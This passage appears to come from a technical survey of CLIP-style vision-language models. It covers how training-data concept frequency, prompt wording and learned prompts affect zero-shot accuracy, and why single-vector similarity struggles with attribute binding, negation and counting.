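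These experiments used at most about 10 million training images, and larger models might behave differently. The mixtures ranked consistently across three base datasets, three kinds of image encoder and the sigmoid loss. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP remained more robust than they were. Kempf and colleagues think CLIP's richer captions may be the reason. If so, language matters somewhat more than Fang and colleagues found.

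*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), which starts from the finding about renditions, reports that a standard method for training the image encoder to ignore style made fine-tuned CLIP models worse, possibly because they lost features learned in pretraining. The paper proposes a method that keeps style information in the encoders and discourages its use only in the final decision. With this method, accuracy fell less steeply than with ordinary fine-tuning as the test images became less familiar.

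### How often a concept appears

A training set has to cover subjects as well as styles. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on concept frequency, the number of training pairs in which the concept appears.

They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from captions. They counted each concept in three steps:

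1. They searched the captions for its words, after reducing all words to their dictionary forms.
2. They ran an image-tagging model over the training images to find those that showed the concept.
3. They counted the pairs that appeared in both lists.

The third step matters because captions often don't match their images. The caption and image shared none of the concepts in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and in 36% of the 15 million pairs in the Flickr collection.

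They then compared these counts with the results of ten CLIP models trained on four datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

With invented values of a = 10 and b = 10, the costs look like this:

| Pairs showing the concept | Accuracy | Extra pairs needed for the last 10 points |
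|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

Each additional 10 points requires ten times as many pairs as the last. Doubling the number of pairs adds 3 points, whether that means finding another hundred pairs or another million. The "exponential data" in the title refers to this relationship. Udandarao and colleagues found the same kind of trend in image search and in 24 models that generate images from text.

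#### Controls and objections

Common concepts are also more likely to have near-copies of their test images in the training set, which could produce the trend by itself. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a collection of 200 million training images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets, using a method from the 2023 study of near-copies. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with synthetic captions, which have a different mix of concepts from web data.

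Neither control shows whether frequency causes the whole difference. The trend compares different concepts within one dataset, and rare concepts tend to differ from common ones in other ways. For example, a tropical kingbird is rarer in captions than a dog, but it is also harder to tell apart from related species. So the slope doesn't reliably predict how much a developer would gain by collecting more pairs for one concept. Each point on the line is also an average over many concepts, and individual concepts can lie well above or below the line.

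Still, the trend is a serious problem for anyone trying to improve a model simply by collecting more web data. More than two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible rates. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though developers had selected the image-text pairs in very different ways. Doubling such a dataset would mostly add pairs that show things that were already common.

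To test performance on rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the least frequent ones, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They named the dataset "Let It Wag!", after the long tail of the distribution. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the larger models, however, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as the models improved.

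OpenAI capped its training data at 20,000 pairs per search term, which kept frequent words from crowding out the rest. But a cap can't create pairs for concepts that hardly anyone photographs. Researchers are still working on how to sample training data with rare concepts in mind, for example in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026).

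### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about whether a model needs training examples of every combination of objects as well as of every object. If it needed every combination, no dataset could be large enough.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how well CLIP matches photos with captions. They selected test photos and captions whose objects each appeared in the training data, but never all together. CLIP found the right image for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations. It was slightly worse at finding the right caption for an image when the combination was new, but its success rate was still high.

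Wiedemer and colleagues could predict a search's success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For two objects that occur in 100 and 1,000,000 training pairs, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, or 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The geometric mean fits because a search fails if the model misses either object, so the rarer one limits success. They conclude that CLIP learns objects separately and can recombine them.

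Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the company an object keeps does matter. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION's captions by their pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would occur together in 0.01% by chance. If they occur together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps PMI from just reflecting how rare the words are. PMI has the same form as the ideal score in contrastive training, with a second word in place of the image.

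Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each showed an ImageNet class together with another object, and asked CLIP to name the class. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Using a much larger model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points. Because an image generator might draw unusual combinations badly, they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photos. The pasted pictures were at most a tenth of the photo's size, but the gap between high-PMI and low-PMI pairs was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on photos edited this way shrank the gap to 1 point on new edited photos but made little difference on the generated images.

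The results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Wiedemer and colleagues' main test, a search succeeded if the right item was among the top ten, and every object in the query helped to find it. In Qu and Xie's test, the model had to name one object while another shifted the embedding away from it. Kitchen surroundings support the label "broom" in a way that a whale beside the broom does not. CLIP can recognise objects in new combinations, but it has also learned which things usually go together, and it relies on that when it classifies.

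### Handwritten digits and the limits of coverage

CLIP classifies MNIST's handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, which is hard to explain with any simple account of what the model has learned. Its training set contained almost no images like these digits but plenty of computer-rendered text, which CLIP reads well.

OpenAI treated the result as a failure to generalise, which is fair because the task is so easy. But guessing would score only about 10%, so most of the skill must have come from other kinds of digits, such as those on signs, screens and printed pages. MNIST resembles the sketches in Kempf and colleagues' experiments with varied training mixtures, where the models had seen the classes but not the style, and related styles made up for part of the loss.

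In their experiments, a model trained on every style of every class scored 24.8 points higher on the test sketches than a model trained on photos alone. Adding other styles accounted for 10.6 of those points, and adding sketches of unrelated objects accounted for another 6.8. The remaining 7.4 required sketches of the tested classes themselves. Roughly 70% of the improvement therefore came from generalisation from related images, but it required a wide range of them, and the same approach gave almost no improvement on doodles.

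Models generalise much less to new names than to new visual styles. A model trained on photos of dogs and sketches of other things can recognise a sketch of a dog, but it can't learn from pictures of other instruments which one is called an ocarina. The training data must include images of ocarinas captioned with that word, and the frequency results suggest that many such images are needed.

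## How the wording of a prompt changes the result

CLIP learns the names of things from captions, so its answer depends on how closely the user's text resembles a caption. Better wording raised the original model's accuracy on ImageNet by almost five percentage points without further training. Researchers have since used language models to write prompts, filled prompts with random words, and adjusted prompts by gradient descent. All three methods can help, but researchers disagree about why.

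### Bare names and templates

Most image datasets number their classes and list the names in a separate file. Little used to depend on those names, and Radford and colleagues suspected that dataset makers had often chosen them haphazardly. A flower dataset and a German traffic-sign dataset seemed to include no names at all, which makes zero-shot classification impossible until someone supplies them.

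Some class names have two meanings. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the construction machine. If both prompts read "crane", the text encoder produces the same vector for both, and the classifier can't tell the classes apart. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but the encoder processes each prompt without seeing the other labels, so its vector for "boxer" may partly represent an athlete.

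A class name on its own also differs from CLIP's training captions, which are rarely a single word. In the statistical theory's terms, a bare name has prompt bias. Using the template "A photo of a {label}." instead raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points.

Templates can supply missing context too. Radford and colleagues got better results on pets by adding "a type of pet" to the prompt, and on satellite images by using "a satellite photo of a {label}". For datasets that test reading, putting quotation marks around the word or number helped.

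CLIP's developers then wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, such as "a bad photo of a {label}" and "a tattoo of a {label}", and averaged the resulting text vectors. This raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. Across 36 datasets, combining templates with averaging improved accuracy by almost 5 points over using the label names alone, about as much as quadrupling the model's compute.

How much of the gain comes from the first template depends on the model. In *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that a smaller CLIP model reached 64.2% accuracy on ImageNet with bare class names, 66.9% with one template and 68.6% with 80. The first template added 2.7 percentage points, and the rest together added 1.7.

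### Averaging the text vectors

To average prompts, the program embeds every version of a class's prompt, takes the mean of the vectors and rescales it to length 1. The classifier then uses this vector for the class instead of one from a single prompt.

As an invented example, suppose each embedding is a vector of two numbers. The first is positive for vans and negative for cars, and the second represents size. Suppose also that the words "big" and "small" change the text vector for "van" a lot but don't change the one for "car". The photo of a small van has the embedding (0.28, −0.96), and the photo of a large van has (0.28, 0.96).

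| Text | Embedding | Similarity to small van | Similarity to large van |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a big van" | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.60 | 0.94 |
| "a photo of a small van" | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.94 | −0.60 |
| average of the two, rescaled | (1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| "car" with either template | (−1, 0) | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With the "big" template alone, the small van's similarity to "van" is −0.60 and its similarity to "car" is −0.28, so the program labels it a car. With the "small" template alone, the program also labels the large van a car. The average of the two van vectors is (0.6, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling. With this vector, the program labels both photos correctly.

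A shift shared by all the class vectors would cancel, so averaging is useful only because templates affect different names differently.

Chen and colleagues object that averaging text vectors blurs the separate clusters that images of a class can form, such as dogs in water and dogs indoors. They average the scores instead. But for K prompts with text vectors $t_1, \dots, t_K$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v\cdot t_k = v\cdot\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k\right)$$

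Apart from rescaling, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average vector, even with a weighted average, as long as the weights are fixed. Averaging scores therefore can't preserve clusters by itself, and any benefit must come mainly from the rest of their method, which trains the vectors on labelled images. Averaging probabilities would give a different result, because the softmax isn't linear. Radford and colleagues averaged embeddings to store only one vector per class, so classifying a large collection with 80 prompts takes about as much computation as using one.

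Writing a good set of templates takes work and some knowledge of the images. In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out that ImageNet's templates include "a black and white photo of the {label}" and "a toy {label}" because ImageNet contains such pictures. For the 15 datasets in their study, OpenAI's templates total 175 different sentences.

### Descriptions written by a language model

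A template has to fit every class, so it can't include details specific to one class, such as a tiger's stripes. A language model can instead write a separate prompt for each class.

In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which visual features distinguish each class in a photo. They turned each feature into a prompt, such as "tiger, which has stripes", and scored a class by the average similarity between the image and all its prompts. A user can see which features matched. In one example, plain CLIP mistook an airliner for an albatross. The description method classified it correctly, and the image only weakly matched the features of a bird.

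Users can also edit the features that GPT-3 lists. Both plain CLIP and the first version of the method recognised mainly Western weddings, and GPT-3's list for weddings included a groom in a tuxedo. Adding other clothing to the list, such as a dashiki or a kimono, made the classifier considerably more accurate on weddings from other cultures.

Some of the features GPT-3 listed were useless or wrong. It described the taste and smell of jackfruit, and it described a wasp for ImageNet's class "Vespa", a scooter brand whose name is Italian for "wasp". CLIP also made mistakes, such as including two Chow Chows, a breed of dog, in its ten best matches for the prompt "lion, which has tawny or golden fur".

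With one large CLIP model, Menon and Vondrick's descriptions raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.6%, the figure for bare class names, to 75.0%. This was slightly below the 75.5% that Pratt and colleagues found for the ordinary method, OpenAI's 80 templates, with a model of the same size.

Pratt and colleagues' own method, CuPL, did better. They asked GPT-3 five questions about each ImageNet class, such as "What does a platypus look like?", and collected ten answers to each. They used the 50 sentences for each class as prompts and averaged their embeddings. CuPL scored 76.7% on ImageNet, and 25 sentences per class were enough to beat the 80 templates. Average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 73.4% to 74.8%, with a gain of 6.5 points on textures but only 0.1 on car models.

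Asking GPT-3 the same three questions for every dataset still improved results on 13 of the 15, but results fell by 1.0 point on cars and 2.1 points on one set of satellite images. Even then, the questions had to specify a "pet boxer", because "boxer" could be as ambiguous to GPT-3 as to CLIP's text encoder.

### Random words do almost as well

These gains could come from CLIP matching images to the features in the descriptions, or from averaging many prompts, which helps by itself. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, separated the two effects by replacing the descriptions with nonsense. Their method, WaffleCLIP, gives each class 30 prompts that end in random words, such as "A photo of a waffle, which has foot loud", or in random characters.

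The table gives a small CLIP model's average accuracy on eight datasets. The rows with descriptions use features generated by GPT-3, in Menon and Vondrick's format.

| Text added to "A photo of a {label}" | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% |
| Descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| One random set of descriptions, the same for all classes | 58.2% |
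| A different random set for each class | 56.8% |
| A different random set for each class, five times as large | 58.0% |
| Descriptions of the class with their words shuffled | 57.6% |
| Descriptions of another class | 55.0% |

Nonsense descriptions did as well as real ones in this test. With a larger CLIP model, the real descriptions scored 0.2 points higher, and with a ResNet they scored 0.6 points higher. Random words also scored higher than 30 prompts drawn from OpenAI's hand-written templates, with 56.3% against 55.6% over eleven datasets.

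In another test, Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. Mean accuracy over the eleven datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% of a single plain template. This suggests that the descriptions don't work by pointing to visible features, because the best match should then be informative. Roth and colleagues conclude that averaging is the main source of the gain.

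Random changes to the text vectors did not help, which makes sense because noise centred on a vector averages back to roughly the same vector. Nonsense in the prompt passes through the text encoder, so averaging the resulting vectors can give a different one. That vector apparently works better, perhaps because longer texts are more like captions.

#### A case for meaning in the same data

The table suggests that the meaning of the added text may matter more than the headline result implies. When all classes get the same extra text, part of its effect is the same for each class and cancels out, whereas different text for each class gives some classes an unfair advantage. That would explain why accuracy was only 56.8%, below the plain template, when each class got a different random set, and why it rose back to 58.0% with larger sets, whose averages are more alike.

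Real descriptions also differ from class to class, so they have the same disadvantage, but they scored 1.8 points more than random sets of about the same size and 3.5 points more than descriptions of the wrong class. Correct meaning seems to help, but in this format it only makes up for the loss from giving every class a different text. The averages are noisy because results on one satellite dataset varied a lot between runs. The three kinds of description ranked the same on ImageNet, where the results were much more stable.

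Adding one well-chosen word to the prompt raised accuracy more than any method in the table. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name what the classes in a dataset have in common and put that word in the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". Without averaging over multiple prompts, this raised mean accuracy across the eight datasets to 59.0%, although three of them had no suitable word and stayed the same. On the satellite images, whose labels include vague names such as "Industrial" and "Residential", accuracy rose from 40.8% to 48.9%. Using another dataset's word usually lowered accuracy. Combining descriptions, random words and the category word gave a mean accuracy of 60.2%.

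Naming an image's style in the prompt can also help. *CoDoL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Adding the style after the class name raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.2%, but the user has to know each image's style.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, tested more directly whether CLIP can use descriptions. Accuracy averaged 78.2% with only the class name in the prompt and 24.3% with only the description. A wrong name lowered the similarity score (cosine similarity multiplied by 100) by 5.91 points on average, while a wrong description after the right name lowered it by 0.23. For flowers, the wrong description scored slightly higher than the right one.

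They attribute this to a bias towards the whole image over its details, and they counter it by comparing the descriptions with random crops of the photo. Their results show that the name matters most, but an accuracy of 24.3% means that descriptions carry some information. When two classes are nearly tied, a small difference in score can decide between them. On textures, a wrong description caused a drop of 0.52 points, compared with 3.40 for a wrong name. On aircraft, a wrong description caused a drop of only 0.02 points. Pratt and colleagues' descriptions also helped most on textures.

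The best evidence that a prompt's meaning matters comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Prompting*. They ask a language model which features separate a class from the ten classes with the most similar names in CLIP's embedding space. For a hammerhead shark, "T-shaped flattened head" is more useful than "smooth gray body", which also fits other sharks. Their method joins three features with "or" to form each prompt and selects a varied set of prompts for each class. For each test image, it gives less weight to prompts whose scores are far from the class's median.

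The results below are for a medium-sized CLIP from 2021. Test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt for each image, is explained further on.

| Method | Average, 11 datasets | ImageNet | Satellite images | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 63.5% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| 80 templates | 64.4% | 68.4% | 47.7% | 66.1% |
| Test-time prompt tuning | 65.1% | 68.9% | 42.9% | 68.9% |
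| CuPL, 50 descriptions | 67.9% | 66.5% | 55.3% | 74.5% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, 50 prompts | 69.3% | 69.4% | 60.3% | 73.7% |

CuPL's lead over the 80 templates is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' claim that descriptions activate knowledge in the model that class names don't. They used the same 80 templates for every dataset, whereas OpenAI uses a single template for flowers, ending in "a type of flower". When Pratt and colleagues compared CuPL with templates suited to each dataset, it led by 1.1 points on flowers, compared with 8.4 in Liu and colleagues' test, although Pratt and colleagues used a larger CLIP. Liu and colleagues also did not include random words in the comparison.

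A second, more convincing experiment kept the procedure the same but asked the language model for general descriptions of each class instead of features that set it apart. Prompts with distinguishing features did better, and their advantage grew when the number of prompts rose from 16 to 50. Both versions average the same number of prompts in the same format, so the difference must come from the content.

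Averaging across prompts probably explains most of the modest gains from the early lists of features. The meaning of the added words matters when they supply information the class name leaves out, such as which sense of "boxer" the user intends, what "Industrial" looks like from above, or how one shark differs from another. The category is probably the most useful single addition to a prompt.

### Learned prompts

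Gradient descent can search for a better prompt if the user has some labelled images. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) introduced a method of this kind, Context Optimization or CoOp. It works as follows:

1. A text encoder normally looks up a vector for each word or piece of a word and then processes the sequence. CoOp replaces the vectors for "a photo of a" with trainable ones and keeps the vectors for the class name.
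2. The program runs this sequence through the text encoder once for each class. This gives the class vectors, which it uses to compute the usual probabilities for a labelled image.
3. It computes the cross-entropy loss.
4. Gradient descent changes the trainable vectors to lower the loss. Both encoders stay frozen.

Sixteen trainable vectors of 512 numbers each, for example, contain 8,192 numbers in total, a tiny fraction of the parameters in CLIP's text encoder. The vectors don't have to match real words, so a person usually can't read the finished prompt. *Mixture of Prompt Learning for Vision Language Models* (2024) notes that classes can share the trainable vectors or each have their own, and that the vectors can also go after or around the class name.

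#### Why unseen classes can suffer

Write C for the shared trainable vectors, v for the image embedding, $p_c$ for the probability the model gives class c, and $y_c$ for the correct answer, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}=\gamma\sum_{c}(p_c-y_c)\,J_c^{\top}v$$

where $J_c$ describes how the text vector of class c moves when C changes. The sum covers only the classes in the training list. Training therefore adjusts the prompt until those text vectors separate the training images, and nothing in the loss controls what the same prompt does to other names.

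Suppose a user trains a prompt on furry breeds of dog. The vectors that work best may make the text encoder emphasise coats. If the user later adds "Sphynx", a hairless breed of cat, the prompt will emphasise coats for that class too, and accuracy on it may be lower than with "a photo of a Sphynx". A prompt trained on only a few labelled photos can also pick up accidental features such as snow, as a linear probe can. If the user trains separate vectors for each class, a class added later has no trained vectors.

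A learned prompt's accuracy on its training classes is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Someone who expects to add classes later should test the prompt on classes left out of training and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary template.

*Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) builds on CoOp with a method called CoCoOp, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an attempt to generalise better to unseen classes. It lets the prompt vary with the image. A small two-layer network h takes the embedding of the image x and produces one vector, which the program adds to each trainable vector. *CoPL*, a later paper on learned prompts, writes this as

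$$\mathbf{v}_m(x)=\mathbf{v}_m+h_\theta(x)$$

where $\mathbf{v}_m$ is the m-th trainable vector and θ stands for the network's parameters. A prompt that can change with the image depends less on one fixed set of vectors fitted to the training classes. But h also learns only from those classes, so this reduces the problem without removing its cause.

The change takes a lot of computation because every image has its own prompts. The program can't reuse stored class vectors, so a list of 1,000 classes requires 1,000 passes through the text encoder for each photo.

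#### Tuning on a single unlabelled image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no labels. The program makes altered copies of the test image, for instance by cropping it, and adjusts the prompt so that the model gives a clear and consistent answer across the copies. In Liu and colleagues' comparison it used 64 versions of each image. A usual measure of clarity is the entropy of the average prediction,

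$$H=-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class c over the copies. Suppose one copy gives "van" 90% and "car" 10%, and another gives each 50%. The average is 70% to 30%, with an entropy of 0.61. If a change to the prompt moves the average to 90% to 10%, the entropy falls to 0.33.

A low-entropy answer is confident but can still be wrong. If the average had favoured "car", the same procedure would have made the model more confident in that mistake. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, TPT averaged 0.7 points more than 80 templates but scored 4.8 points less on satellite images. TPT also has to process many copies of every image and adjust the prompt each time, while the templates need no extra computation once the program has stored the class vectors. Researchers have since also tuned prompts to defend against attacks.

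### When a method stops being zero-shot

CoOp and CoCoOp are few-shot methods because they train on labelled examples. If the user then applies the learned prompt to a different dataset without training on its labels, the test on that dataset is zero-shot. TPT is also zero-shot because it uses the test image but not its label.

Descriptions from a language model also count as zero-shot if the language model receives only the class names. But they bring in outside knowledge, so Roth and colleagues present random words as the stricter form of zero-shot classification.

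*Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a method that is borderline zero-shot. A model that accepts images describes ten pictures of each class, and a language model combines the ten descriptions into one. This step involves no CLIP-style training on labels, but someone has to sort the pictures by class first, which labels them. If the pictures come from the dataset under test, the method is closer to few-shot learning.

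Hand-written templates need no labels either, unless researchers pick the best ones by their accuracy on labelled images.

### Wording and the models of 2026

It is harder to tell how much templates help the strongest current models, because evaluators now use them routinely. The comparison in *Clipstral* uses the 2021 templates for every model, including the 80 for ImageNet, and doesn't test class names without a template. Class names still needed manual editing. For a dataset of people making breakfast, Mistral wrote six new templates and changed labels such as "friedegg" to "a fried egg".

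Wording still mattered in the larger of OpenAI's original models. Liu and colleagues tested seven of the original models, and their method beat a single template by 3.3 to 5.8 points, with a gain of 4.5 points on the largest. The stronger models of 2026 probably have less to gain.

Embedders built from generative models can take an instruction along with the image, and its wording also affects the result. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding, Mistral adapted this instruction to the task but kept the neutral "Represent the user's input." for the class texts. The task wording therefore changes the image's vector but not the class vectors. A model with separate image and text encoders can't do this, because its image encoder receives no text.

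For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, instructions written for the task raised average accuracy from 69.8% to 72.9% on images and from 58.2% to 61.7% on videos. But when the same model matched videos with captions, the neutral instruction did slightly better than the task-specific one, with 66.8% against 66.2%. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 puts fixed phrases before the text but not before the image. The phrases for classification lowered its average on images from 69.8% to 69.0%, while those for search raised its image-search results by 2.0 points.

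#### An archive where no wording was enough

Lutsai (2025), in *Page image classification for content-specific data processing*, used CLIP to sort scanned pages from a Czech archaeological archive. The categories separate drawings, photos, tables and text, and distinguish handwriting, typewriting and print. Lutsai tested four of OpenAI's CLIP models with nine sets of category descriptions, which ranged from a few words per category to detailed notes on layout. Two of the sets came from research tools built on GPT-4 and Gemini.

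The mean zero-shot accuracy was 35.7%. The best combination, one of the smaller models with the most detailed descriptions, reached about 50%, while the largest model, which also used the highest image resolution, reached at most 41.7%. Neither longer descriptions nor larger models were consistently better. Averaging the description sets gave results above the overall mean but didn't solve the problem.

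A likely reason is that the categories follow the archive's own needs. People who post scanned pages on the web more often mention the subject than whether a table was typed or printed, so CLIP's training captions would contain little about that distinction. That would be residual dependence, which better prompts can't reduce. After seven passes through labelled pages, a fine-tuned CLIP classified 99.1% of the test pages correctly. Even a random forest, an older and much simpler classifier, reached 75.3% when trained on labelled pages.

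## What a single similarity score fails to capture

Some prompts fail however carefully the user words them. CLIP turns "the grass eats the horse", "no dog" and "seven cups" into class vectors like any others, but the resulting classifiers depend mostly on which things the text mentions. A search engine that uses CLIP returns yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat", as Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Is CLIP ideal?*

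### Four tests

ARO, a 2022 benchmark, pairs a photo with its correct caption and a rearranged version of that caption. The relation test swaps the two things in the relation, so the model has to choose between "the horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse". Guessing scores 50%, and a small CLIP model from 2021 scored 63% in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025).

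A second ARO test swaps attributes, so that "a red car and a blue dog" becomes "a blue car and a red dog". Researchers call the ability to tell such captions apart attribute binding. CLEVR-bind tests it with pictures of rendered shapes. If a picture shows a purple cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong answers can include "a purple sphere".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, which tests negation with two tasks. In one, the model must find images that contain one thing and lack another. In the other, it chooses among captions that differ only in which things they affirm or deny.

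The table gives results from Kang and colleagues. NegCLIP is a CLIP fine-tuned with rearranged captions as wrong answers.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP, small | SigLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in photos (ARO) | 50.0% | 61.3% | 48.4% | 72.4% |
| Attributes of rendered shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25.0% | 31.9% | 26.0% | 33.2% |
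| Choosing a caption with negation (NegBench, COCO photos) | 25.0% | 39.2% | 26.3% | 31.4% |

CountBench, from *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), tests counting with web images that people checked by hand. In *CountCLIP* (2024), the small CLIP gave the right number for 27.5% of these images, compared with about 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning on 2,000 counting images raised this to 28.9% at best. The 2023 paper had used 200,000 such images and reported a clear improvement, so the small gain may only reflect too little data. All these scores come from models released between 2021 and 2023, and newer ones may do better.

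### What training rewards

During training, CLIP only has to pick an image's caption out of a batch, and the other captions are nearly always about something else. A model can match a photo of a horse eating grass to its caption by detecting a horse and grass. It would need word order only if the batch also contained "the grass eats the horse". It can also match a photo to "seven cups" without counting, unless another caption mentions a different number of cups.

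Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, puts a number on this incentive. Suppose a fraction π of the wrong captions use exactly the same words as the right one in a different arrangement. In a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image, a model that distinguishes arrangements perfectly can beat one that ignores them by at most

$$\pi\ln 2$$

plus a term that is tiny if unrelated captions are easy to reject. If one wrong caption in ten million is such a rearrangement, the reward is at most 0.00000007. CLIP's batches have 32,767 wrong captions per image, but at that rate only about one image in 300 would meet a rearranged caption in its batch.

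Lo also proves that consistently scoring the swapped caption above the correct one adds almost nothing to a model's loss when swaps are rare. This makes scores below chance, such as SigLIP's 13.3%, less surprising. The lowest possible loss still requires correct binding, as does the ideal score in the statistical theory, but training pushes models only very weakly toward it.

Negation is also hard to learn because people seldom write captions about what a photo lacks, and the contrastive loss handles the few they do write badly. "An image without a turtle" fits almost every other image in the batch, but the loss counts all those pairings as wrong matches. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) therefore adds separate losses for negation, one of which pushes an image away from captions that deny something it shows.

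### The geometric argument

Kang and colleagues argue that better training data can't solve the problem. Even ideal encoders that put every vector in the best possible position, they argue, can't meet all the requirements at once if each image and each text gets a single vector of length 1. One requirement is that a photo of a car and a ball must match "car" and "ball" better than the name of anything absent. Another is that photos of the same object in different colours must be closer to each other than to photos of other objects.

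From these requirements they derive a contradiction with attribute binding:

1. The best vector for a photo of two objects points in the direction of the sum of the vectors for each object alone.
2. A red car is still mostly a car, so its vector is the car's vector, slightly shortened, plus a small multiple p of the text vector for "red". If "red" is equally close to cars and balls, a red ball gets the same addition. Black adds a multiple q of its own text vector.
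3. The vector for a red car and a black ball therefore points in the direction of

$$(1-\delta)(v_{\text{car}}+v_{\text{ball}})+p\,t_{\text{red}}+q\,t_{\text{black}}$$

where δ is the small amount of shortening. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, so no text can score differently on the two photos.

For negation, Kang and colleagues derive that the vector for "not a dog" must be the exact opposite of the vector for "dog". But then

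$$(-t_{\text{dog}})\cdot(-t_{\text{cat}})=t_{\text{dog}}\cdot t_{\text{cat}}$$

so "not a dog" and "not a cat" are no more alike than "dog" and "cat", even though the negated phrases fit nearly all the same pictures. They find a similar conflict for spatial relations.

*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) gives an earlier impossibility proof that uses a much stricter requirement. Every description that fits an image must score exactly 1, and every description whose negation fits must score −1. "A dog" and "a beach" must then have identical vectors if even one photo shows both, which would be undesirable in any useful model.

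#### Do the assumptions hold?

The binding proof depends on more than the requirements it starts from. Those requirements are only about which of two similarities must be larger, and many arrangements of vectors satisfy them. Kang and colleagues first replace them with a single optimum, then assume that redness changes every object's vector in the same way. When they added random noise to the vectors, the two photos' vectors stayed nearly parallel. But a trained encoder could make those two vectors differ systematically, which random noise doesn't test, and the paper's condition for binding only requires that they not be exactly parallel.

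A small systematic difference between the vectors is enough to tell the two captions apart. Suppose every image and text vector gets one more coordinate, which is 0.1 for a red car with a black ball and −0.1 for a black car with a red ball. The other coordinates shrink by half a percent to keep the vector's length at 1. The correct caption's score gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the swapped caption's score loses 0.01. With γ at 100, this difference of 0.02 gives the correct caption a probability of 88%. Rankings of objects stay the same unless their scores were almost tied.

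Lo cites a more general result that two earlier papers established independently. If each vector has N numbers, suitable positions exist for scenes of up to N/2 objects, or 256 objects when N is 512. Objects in the image then rank above absent ones, and each image matches its own caption better than any other scene's caption. The guaranteed difference may be very small, and the result doesn't show that an encoder can learn such positions or extend them to new sentences. It also covers only objects and their attributes, so it doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' arguments about negation and spatial relations.

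The negation argument depends on another questionable requirement, that "dog" be the text least similar to "not a dog". A classifier doesn't need this, because it can find photos without dogs by looking for low similarity to "dog". *SpaceVLM* (2025) builds on a related idea, treating each concept as a region of the embedding space that a similarity threshold can mark off.

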